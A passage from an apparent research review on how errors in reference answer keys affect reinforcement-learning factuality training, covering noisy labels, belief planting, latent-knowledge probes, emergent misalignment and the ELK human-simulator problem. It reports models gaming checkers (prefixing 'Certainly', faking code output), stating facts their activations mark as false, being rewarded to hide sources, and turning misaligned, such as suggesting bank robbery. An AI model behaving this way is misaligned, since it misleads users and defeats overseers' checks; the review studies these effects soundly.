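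More recent evidence suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave a version of OLMo-2 an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem, and assigned rewards by coin toss. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Random tokens without the instruction produced a sharply different result. Apparently, the instruction elicited a useful way of working, which some of the random updates happened to reinforce.

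If a model's test scores rise after training against an encyclopedia, the developer therefore can't assume that the model learned anything from it. Part of the rise may come from changes in format or style that a random reward would also have produced. Most published factuality training has no random-reward comparison to rule this out.

### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, shows that many of the "incorrect" answers behind the 24.1-point gain were correct, which weakens the gain as evidence that wrong labels don't matter. Shao and colleagues had made the labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers that an automatic check marked wrong. Zhu and Kang examined 20 and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases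 the check failed to recognize the right answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every correct answer it could find for each problem and removed 16.4% of the labels, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining labels. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems. Some of the competition problems were published after the model was released, so it can't have memorized them. Training on wrong labels worked no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

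The model trained on wrong labels still scored higher than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but it scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. Training had made the model more consistent but narrowed the range of problems it could solve, a loss that a single-attempt test would not have shown.

During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones. The wrong labels came from its own mistakes, so it could reproduce them easily, and each reward made it more likely to repeat the mistake. The average drop in test scores grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang found no threshold below which wrong labels were safe.

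Labels that the model would never have chosen can also do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that the model matches such a label only by accident. With 16 answers sampled per problem, a single accidental match gets an advantage of +3.87, while every other answer loses probability, including any correct ones. Yang and colleagues instead used strings that the model was unlikely to write. These labels wasted training but didn't teach specific falsehoods. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests still rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with a tenth of the labels replaced and 36.1% with half replaced.

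Yang and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the mislabelled problems. When half of the labels were wrong, the model's most frequent answers to these problems at first became more accurate at about the same pace as its answers to correctly labelled ones, but later fell behind. Learning from the correctly labelled problems helped the model with the mislabelled ones for a while, because the same methods solve both.

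Algorithms that correct for errors in the reward didn't make up for wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tested one that adjusts the training update for a known error rate. Even with the true error rates, it did no better than plain GRPO. The correction assumes that errors are random, so it can't identify which questions have wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, every algorithm they tried scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean data.

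### Mistakes that people made

Errors in an encyclopedia come from people more often than from the model being trained. Zhu and Kang tested the effect of human errors with BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. Then they trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original examples and, separately, on the corrected ones. On a test set that others had also corrected, the models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. The reward-correcting algorithm gave no consistent improvement here either, and one model did significantly worse with it.

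Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles training on an ordinary faulty reference. The errors were real, many arose from ambiguous questions, and each stayed the same through ten passes over the data. The models were also much larger than in most such studies. However, the test measured only how well the models wrote new queries, so it doesn't show whether they had memorized the 372 faulty ones.

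Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about memorization in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They corrupted the labels for mathematics problems, science questions, and graph and grid puzzles by substituting wrong answers that the model itself often gave. Qwen models, whose pretraining included a great deal of mathematics and science, still did fairly well in those two subjects. When half or more of the labels were wrong, Qwen did worse on new puzzles and Llama did worse on new mathematics problems.

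Llama's reward during training rose at nearly the same pace whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it learned wrong labels about as easily as right ones. Its written reasoning often did not support its answers, another sign of memorization. After further pretraining on mathematics and practice with worked reasoning, a small Llama model learned methods that carried over to new problems even when the rewards contained errors. For an obscure date there may be no method to learn, so a model trained on such dates is probably more like Llama before this extra training, whichever family the model belongs to.

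### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with systematic ones by building checkers whose mistakes followed a rule. Their models added and subtracted decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew the true answer. When a checker wrongly rejected answers in a particular format, the models usually learned to avoid the format and ended up nearly as accurate as with a perfect checker. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese when one checker rejected every correct answer written in English.

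Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted anything that contained the word "Certainly", Qwen began its answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic. Because every answer then passed, training could no longer improve its accuracy, which stopped at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model imitated computer code and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. These outcomes depended on how often the model already used the word and whether the habits that came with it helped or hurt the arithmetic. The checker's initial error rate didn't predict them.

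A model can't learn such a trick from a single wrong entry, because writing "1986" earns a reward only on the question about Varga. Leaving claims out is closer to a general trick, because a reward that penalizes only contradictions doesn't penalize omissions on any subject.

Some persistent errors do no visible damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang trained small models using the original tests as the reward, then repeated the training with a separate set of about 105 tests per task. For the main model, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other tasks differed by only 0.20 points. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang audited contained real bugs. Their share did not grow during the 400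 steps of training, and the untrained models already wrote the same faulty programs.

Tests that accept a faulty program repeat the same mistake every time, as an encyclopedia with an error does. But they normally accept the correct program too, so neither program has an advantage. An answer key that gives 1986 when the correct year is 1988 rejects the right answer, so it pushes the model away from the truth as well as accepting a falsehood.

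After comparing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of damage an error does depends on its structure, and the amount depends on its frequency. Random errors mostly delay learning. Errors that a model can reliably trigger can halt its progress or destroy its performance. Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes gradually lower accuracy. If this is right, the findings of Lv and colleagues and of Zhu and Kang don't contradict each other, because scattered reversals and fixed wrong answers are different kinds of error.

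Gupta and Joshi classify wrong labels as errors that a policy can't exploit. This makes sense for mathematics, where no single habit earns the reward on every mislabelled problem. But a model can still earn the reward by memorizing each wrong answer, and the 149% higher reward in Zhu and Kang's experiment shows how easily it finds them. Memorized answers matter more for facts, because users may well ask questions that appeared in training.

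### Scattered errors and consistent falsehoods

Models are pretrained on text that contradicts itself, which affects the answers they generate during reinforcement learning. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the wrong solutions contained random errors, while in others all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

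To find out which side the models favoured, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution would exaggerate the model's preference for the truth, because the model divides the probability of random errors among many different ones.

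The table gives the share for two model sizes. The larger model used a different architecture and was tested on new problems, so the shares are best compared within each column.

| Wrong solutions in the training text | 86 million parameters | 474 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 59.0% | 54.9% |
| One false rule | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| Varied errors, predictable from a digit in the problem | – | 43.4% |
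| None | – | 97.2% |

The models modestly favoured the correct solution over random errors but showed no preference between the correct solution and a consistent false rule. On the same text, models with fewer than 86 million parameters did not favour the correct solution even over random errors. The pattern in larger models held up to 3.08 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than commercial models.

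At the model size where the correct solution's share was 43.4%, that solution still had more probability than the particular wrong solution the training rule picked. Its share fell below half because other wrong solutions also took some probability, so the figure doesn't mean that models came to prefer the false answers. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each solution, was an exception to the general pattern, since the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% against it. Krestnikov originally attributed the preference for truth to compression, on the theory that a true system takes less information to describe. Two experiments built to show this failed to do so, and the revised paper withdraws the claim that the preference depends on how much information the false system takes to describe.

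Models that would otherwise show no preference between a correct and a false solution can come to prefer the false one when it is repeated more often in training. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% did, models ranked the false solution higher in 90% of pairs.

Krestnikov also tried this with Wikipedia, mixing original paragraphs with copies in which one name consistently replaced another, such as "Japan" for every "France". Models ranked the original above the altered copy in only 46% to 49% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so the consistent substitution was as easy to learn as the truth. In the mathematics experiments, false statements were harder to learn only when they were inconsistent with one another, which made them unpredictable.

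### Which errors an encyclopedia contains

A reference can contain several of these kinds of error at once:

| Error in the reference | Closest experimental case | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| A typing mistake that the model never produces | Inactive labels (Yang and colleagues) | It learns nothing from the question |
| A wrong year that the model sometimes gives | The model's own mistakes (Zhu and Kang) | It gives that year more often |
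| A hoax that many publications have copied | A repeated false rule (Krestnikov) | It may already believe the hoax more than the truth, and the reward adds to this |
| A mistaken convention behind many entries | A predictable error (Krestnikov) | It may apply the convention to new questions |

The wrong year for Varga belongs in one of the top two rows, depending on the model's pretraining data. The claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster belongs in the third row. The founding dates of Colombian municipalities in SimpleQA could belong in the last row, if their sources use the same mistaken definition of a founding.

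An outdated snapshot also resembles a consistent false rule, unlike scattered typing mistakes, because its stale entries all describe the world on the same date. A model trained against the Wikipedia dump of December 2021 could earn full reward by learning to answer every question as of that month, and it could apply the same rule to questions that never appeared in training.

The random reversals used by Lv and colleagues are a poor model for any of these. They more closely resemble the mistakes of a checker that occasionally misreads a passage, so a model's tolerance for 40% random errors is weak evidence of how it will handle wrong entries.

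These reinforcement-learning experiments all used mathematics, science questions, puzzles, programming or SQL. Krestnikov tested altered Wikipedia paragraphs, but without rewards. Some of the results probably won't carry over to encyclopedic facts. Isolated facts share no method, so a wrong label should harm the fact it concerns more than the mathematics results suggest, and harm the model's other knowledge less.

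Researchers could easily miss this pattern in test scores. A model might answer 1986 every time someone asks about Varga while its accuracy on a thousand other chemists stays the same. To detect the damage, researchers would have to ask about the facts whose entries they had altered, in both the original wording and new wording. They would also have to allow "I don't know" as an answer, since the experiments here mostly rewarded a definite answer and gave abstaining no credit.

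Results may also differ between models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and few used one larger than 32 billion parameters. Larger models can recall far more facts from pretraining, so a wrong reference entry may be less likely to change their answers, but they have also learned more errors that such an entry could reinforce.

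## Whether a model believes what it was rewarded for saying

Suppose that a model trained against the faulty article now answers 1986 when someone asks when Ilse Varga left Pécs. That answer doesn't show how far the change reaches. Varga was born in 1931, so asking her age when she left would test whether the model also reasons with the new date. Researchers can look inside the model too, using probes like those of Elbadry and colleagues, to see whether its activations still mark 1988 as the true year. There are three main outcomes:

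| Outcome | "When did she leave Pécs?" | "About how old was she when she left?" | Year the activations mark as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow repetition | 1986 | 57 | Either |
| Integration | 1986 | 55 | 1986 |
| Latent truth | 1986 | 55 or 57 | 1988 |

An error that the model only repeats narrowly affects questions like those in training, while one it has integrated also affects other answers. If the truth remains latent in the model, the correct date may still be recoverable, but the model is stating something its activations represent as false. In the closest experiments, researchers mostly planted falsehoods through supervised training, not through rewards based on a faulty encyclopedia.

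### How deep a planted fact goes

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines belief depth by whether a model uses a planted fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. The researchers measured this by planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

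The researchers compared three ways of planting a fact: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the model's weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 documents that another model had written as if the fact were true. One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. To see whether the model used this fact, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the fact by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false, and by having Claude argue against the fact over several turns.

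Models trained on documents usually passed both kinds of test, and longer reasoning rarely changed their answers. Prompted models used the false fact but often abandoned it when challenged. Weight edits often changed one aspect of a fact but not what follows from it. Document training worked less well for the most implausible claims. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

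Document training typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents per fact. When Slocum and colleagues used paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that used the fact indirectly. Rewarding one entry in an answer key is more like training on paraphrases, so in most cases the model probably learns to repeat the answer without integrating it. A model is more likely to have already integrated an error like the Alan MacMasters hoax, which it may have read in newspapers, books and official pages.

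Models also adopted plausible falsehoods more easily. The probability that a model gave the false version beforehand explained roughly 60% of the variation in most of the measures. A date that is wrong by two years should therefore be easier to plant than a false law of physics.

Calling any of this "belief" is open to dispute. Slocum and colleagues drew on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. Someone who thinks belief also requires understanding can still accept the measurements without using the word.

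Internal measurements are also hard to interpret. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the events dated after the model's data ended and three of the five plausible earlier ones. The researchers caution that a probe can separate planted facts from real ones without showing that the model disbelieves them. The probe may have picked up on quirks of the training documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

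### Correct answers inside models trained to err

In an earlier experiment, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues looked directly for latent knowledge. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum when the prompt contained Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. "Knowledge" here means information about the right answer that such a probe can extract.

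The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts in ranking true answers above false ones. It recovered 75% when trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. Results varied by subject, and on hard science questions it recovered only 40%.

Training also encouraged these models to retain the truth, because it still required correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared. Training on Varga's article would not encourage this, because it never requires the answer 1988.

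Later methods extract other kinds of hidden knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue was the most effective way to expose the fact. *MechELK* (2026), which combines several ways of reading and altering activations, reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive.

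In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B entirely on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sports, so that no training context rewarded the truth. Asked new questions in the same subject, the model wrote wrong answers of the kind it had trained on. When it had to choose between written options, it still gave the true answer more probability.

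But the more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly their probe could distinguish answers of that kind from true ones. The option probabilities suggest that the models retained the truth, while the probe suggests that it was fading, so whether the models "believed" their answers depends on the measure. All these questions were also new to the model. A model might retain less of the truth about a date that its training had repeatedly contradicted.

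### Rewarding a model for accepting false facts

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if the fact were true. A response that mentions the prompt as the source of the fact does not count as belief.

The first experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document. The model was then asked simple questions about false facts that had not appeared in training. Its belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. The model had learned a general habit of accepting the marked text, including new falsehoods.

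Some responses still revealed where the fact came from, with phrases such as "the provided facts state". Sutradhar and Roger therefore added a short stage of GRPO. The reward was 1 if the model acted on the false fact without naming its source in its reasoning or answer, and 0 otherwise. On false claims from two public datasets, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model had belief rates of about 0.55 before this stage. Afterwards, the rates for these two and a third model were between 0.74 and 1.00.

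Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward could teach a model to stop mentioning the source without changing what it believes. To check this, they used a tool that translates activations in the middle of the network into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained models they were about as rare as they were for true facts. When a user insisted that the fact was wrong, however, the trained models gave it up more often than models trained on 10,000 documents about that one fact.

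Model size may also matter. After supervised training alone, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of new false facts, but it acted on them at most 20% of the time without naming the prompt.

In factuality training, the policy usually can't see the reference, so it can't look up the reference's answer to a new question. But the experiment points to a risk in any reward that favours bare statements over attributed ones. "Wikipedia gives 1986" lets the user see where the date came from, and a reward that discourages the attribution removes that information whether or not the model believes the date.

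### Training on what a model already believes

A developer can also train a model only on claims it already accepts, without trying to change its beliefs. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares this with training on reference-checked text. In this study, a model "believes" a claim if a probe reading the model's activations classifies the claim as supported.

Three models of about 7 billion parameters wrote biographies, which a program split into atomic claims. A filter removed the claims that failed its check, and another model joined the rest into new training text. The researchers kept the same number of claims in each version so that length couldn't explain the results. The table shows the share of supported claims when the trained models wrote about people outside the training set.

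| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia's own text | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Model's text, keeping claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's text, keeping claims that the probe accepts | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The text filtered by the probe contained more errors than the text filtered against Wikipedia, but it produced more accurate models. The same was true for plot summaries and medical terms. The advantage ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points across the nine combinations of model and subject, and was generally greatest for subjects that rarely appear in web text. The likely explanation is that training on unfamiliar facts harms models, as Lin's and Gekhman's teams also reported.

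This filter depends on the reference more than one might expect from the word "belief". The probe learned from the labels of a checker that compared claims with Wikipedia, and the same checker scored the final models against Wikipedia. If a model's activations supported 1988, the probe might keep that date where a check against Varga's article would delete it, but the final test would count it as an error. The study therefore shows that familiar claims make good training text, but it can't show that a model's beliefs correct the reference's mistakes. The gains also came with much shorter answers, as Mistral's biographies went from 63 claims to about 11. It declined to write 29% of them, compared with 1% before training.

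### Misbehaviour on unrelated questions

Training on wrong answers can affect more than a model's accuracy. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers in a single area: health, law, car maintenance or secure programming. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In many of the areas, the trained model gave misaligned answers at a significant rate. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The effect was stronger in a version of the model without safety training.

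In a supervised version of the experiment, GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues traced such behaviour to features in the model's activations that correspond to characters, including one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Some models trained with rewards described themselves as a "bad boy" in their written reasoning.

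Much of this training data was harmful as well as wrong, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar effect with harmless subjects. As the mathematics answers in the training data became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. They suggest the cause is a conflict between what the model states and what it still believes.

One study trained models on false versions of 12 recent events. The training answers came either from a model instructed to assert the falsehood or from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. Training on the story-based answers led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among the models trained on the instructed answers, those whose activations still favoured the true version more strongly tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

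This supports the explanation, but the earlier experiment fits it less well because it showed the opposite pattern, with misalignment rising as the probe became worse at telling the trained answers from true ones. The experiments also used only supervised training, so it isn't clear that rewarding a model for giving a date it doesn't believe would have the same effect.

### How much wrong data it takes

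In OpenAI's reinforcement-learning experiment, the grader favoured incorrect answers to every question. A faulty reference does so on only a few. Other experiments mixed wrong answers with correct ones, all through supervised training:

| Study | Wrong data | Share of training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | 25% | Misalignment appears |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | 75% | Misalignment appears |
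| Wang and colleagues | Either of these | 5% | "Toxic persona" feature more active, no visible misalignment |
| Hu and colleagues | Misleading medical advice | 1% | Honesty score falls by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8% in Llama 3.1 8B |

The figures in the last row come from *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its honesty score measures whether a model under pressure contradicts its own belief, defined as its answer to a neutral question. Its deception rate is less consistent. For Llama, the rate was 25.7% with no bad advice in the mixture, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. The 1% result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish a reliable threshold.

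An ordinary reference might have errors in 3% of its entries, which is well below the level at which Wang and colleagues saw misalignment but above the lowest level that Hu and colleagues tested. These errors also differ from bad medical advice, which can endanger a patient. An article that gives a date as 1986 instead of 1988 is just mistaken, and a model that is unsure of the date has little belief for the training to contradict.

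Reinforcement learning can increase the share of training that comes from wrong entries. Suppose an answer key covers 1,000 questions and 30 of its answers (3%) are wrong. On 800 of the 970 correctly keyed questions, the model's sampled answers are either all right or all wrong. GRPO doesn't update the model on those, so only 170 correctly keyed questions affect training. If the model sometimes gives the key's false answer on half of the 30 faulty questions, then 15 of the 185 questions that affect training, or about 8%, reward a falsehood.

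The form of the training data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did cause misalignment. Factuality training also uses model-written answers, but their content is seldom similar.

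Reference entries probably cause the most trouble when a model has good reason to reject them. For example, an outdated reference might reward "Tom Wolf" after the model has learned that Josh Shapiro is governor. Correct updates might carry a similar risk, because a new fact that contradicts a model's knowledge looks false to the model even when it is true, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out. They did not test such updates, or events after the model's data ended.

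Correct examples can also undo the damage. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred of them restored a misaligned GPT-4o almost completely, even when the examples came from a different subject. The correct entries in ordinary factuality training would provide such examples throughout, so a few wrong ones are less likely to cause severe misalignment.

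## The argument that training rewards conformity and not truth

Even if a few wrong entries rarely make a model misbehave, they might change the rule by which it answers factual questions. A model that once stated what its evidence supported could end up stating whatever its reference contains. The argument that factuality training has this effect has five premises:

1. The reward depends on the truth only through the reference and the checker.
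2. Some questions are divergent, meaning that the reference's answer is not the true one.
3. On divergent questions, reporting the reference's answer earns more than reporting the truth.
4. Training moves the policy towards answers that earn more, so on divergent questions it moves towards the reference.
5. What the policy learns on those questions generalizes into a rule of reporting the reference.

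If all five premises are true, factuality training teaches conformity. The first four concern only the questions in the training set, and imply that the model will get some of them wrong, such as by answering 1986 for the year Ilse Varga left Pécs. Under premise 5, the model's answers to other questions will also follow the reference, and would change if the reference did.

### When the reference's answer earns more

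Premise 1 follows from how these systems compute rewards. Most reference entries may be correct, so rewarding agreement usually rewards truth, but when an entry is wrong, the reward cannot correct for it. If Varga had left in 1990 and the article still gave 1986, every answer would earn the same reward as it does now. A live web search may pick up corrections sooner, but the reward would still depend on a reference. The policy can still learn the truth another way, because the starting model learned from many sources besides the reference.

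The contradictions in Wikipedia and the faults in SimpleQA's answer key establish premise 2. The argument works better for mistaken and outdated entries than for contested ones. If historians disagree about who first synthesized Varga's compound, nobody can show that the article names the wrong chemist, only that it leaves out the dispute.

Premise 3 fails when the checker overrides the reference often enough. When reference answers were swapped at random, Llama-3.3-70B accepted the true answer more often than the reference answer, so training on its verdicts would have rewarded true answers more often.

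Even where the reference's answer would earn more, the policy has to produce it before training can reinforce it. A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, makes this precise. As *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) applies it, the average level of a feature $f$ in a model's answers changes in one step by about

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

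where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r$ the reward. Let $f$ be 1 for an answer that gives 1986 and 0 for any other. With a right-or-wrong answer key, $f$ and $r$ are then identical on this question, and their covariance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers giving 1986. It is 0.19 when a quarter of the answers give that year and zero when none do. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about traits in general: a trait that no sampled answer displays can't spread, however well it would correlate with reward.

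Premise 3 still holds if the reward penalizes only contradictions, but the policy may then move towards omitting the date instead of matching the reference.

### How far training moves the policy

Premise 4 is true as a statement about direction. How far the policy moves depends on the length of training and on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best achievable policy is the starting policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. For Varga's two dates this gives

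$$\frac{\pi^*(1986)}{\pi^*(1988)} = \frac{\pi_0(1986)}{\pi_0(1988)}\; e^{(r_{1986}-r_{1988})/\beta}$$

The table shows how often the policy would give 1986 at that optimum if the two rewards differ by 1 and the model never gives any other year.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Model starts at 1% for 1986 | Model starts at 30% for 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 76% |
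| 1.0 | 3% | 54% |

A strong penalty therefore protects a true answer if the model was already confident of it, but does much less if the model was unsure. It protects false answers equally well. If the article were right and the model began with only a 1% chance of giving the correct year, the same figures would apply, and a penalty of 0.5 would leave the model wrong 93% of the time. A developer who uses the penalty to block the reference's errors will also block most of the reference's corrections to the model's confident mistakes.

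These figures describe where long training ends. A model that meets the question about Varga once or twice will stop well short of them.

What remains of the first four premises supports a narrower claim than the argument needs. If the checker follows the reference and the model sometimes gives the wrong year or leaves the year out, training makes the true year less likely, though how much less varies widely. This is a reason to expect wrong answers on particular questions, but a model can learn to answer 1986 for Varga without learning anything about encyclopedias.

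### Two rules that earn the same reward

A truthful policy and one that conforms to the reference earn different rewards only on questions where the reference differs from the truth. An ordinary training set has few such questions, so it barely distinguishes the two policies, and where it does, it favours the conforming one.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed a problem with the same structure in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Its reporter can read the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter by watching videos and labelling the answers.

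Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever people can judge the scene correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows it, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

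In factuality training, the encyclopedia corresponds to the person watching the video, and divergent questions to the tampered camera. The report raises two separate worries about such a setup. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces them.

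Christiano and colleagues regard the inductive bias as the deeper problem. They argue that if learning favoured the honest reporter, it would tolerate some errors in the labels. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be safe. That is a demanding standard for a reference. At an error rate of 3%, 300 of the 10,000 examples would be wrong. One remedy they suggest is to penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. This would help with vague or incomplete entries, but the article on Varga clearly contradicts 1988. They note that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is more worried about the errors themselves, at least for very powerful systems, because the best fit to the labels will always be a model of the labeller.

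The report doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. It looks for strategies that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible. Still, it has proved hard to make training favor an honest reporter over a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's state. A human simulator could pass that test by using the state as a random number to choose among stories a person would find believable.

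The analogy also has a gap that weakens premise 5. A human simulator needs a model of the human, and a conforming policy needs to know what the reference contains, but the policy usually can't see the reference during factuality training. It may have learned Wikipedia's errors in pretraining, so it could follow the rule "report what Wikipedia says" on new questions. No such rule could reproduce a typing mistake in a private answer key, which the model can only memorize. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible when the reference is well known and the errors are older than the model's pretraining data.

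### Students that outgrow their teachers

The main experimental evidence against premise 5 comes from models that learned from an unreliable teacher and outperformed it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) trained small language models on correct labels, used them to label new examples, and then fine-tuned much larger models on those imperfect labels. Under the simplest version of premise 5, the large models should have reproduced the small models' judgments, including their mistakes.

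They measured the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and one that did as well as if every label had been right would have a PGR of 1. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 90% accuracy with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.5.

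On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. The proposed explanation is that a strong model already represents the task well, so weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. Adding a training term that rewarded the student model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the recovery to nearly 80%. Larger student models also copied fewer of the weaker model's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to store them.

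The results were much weaker for predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had copied some of the errors. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

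Later theory fits this pattern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the teacher's quality and the training objective. It also warns that too much training makes the student overfit to weak supervision.

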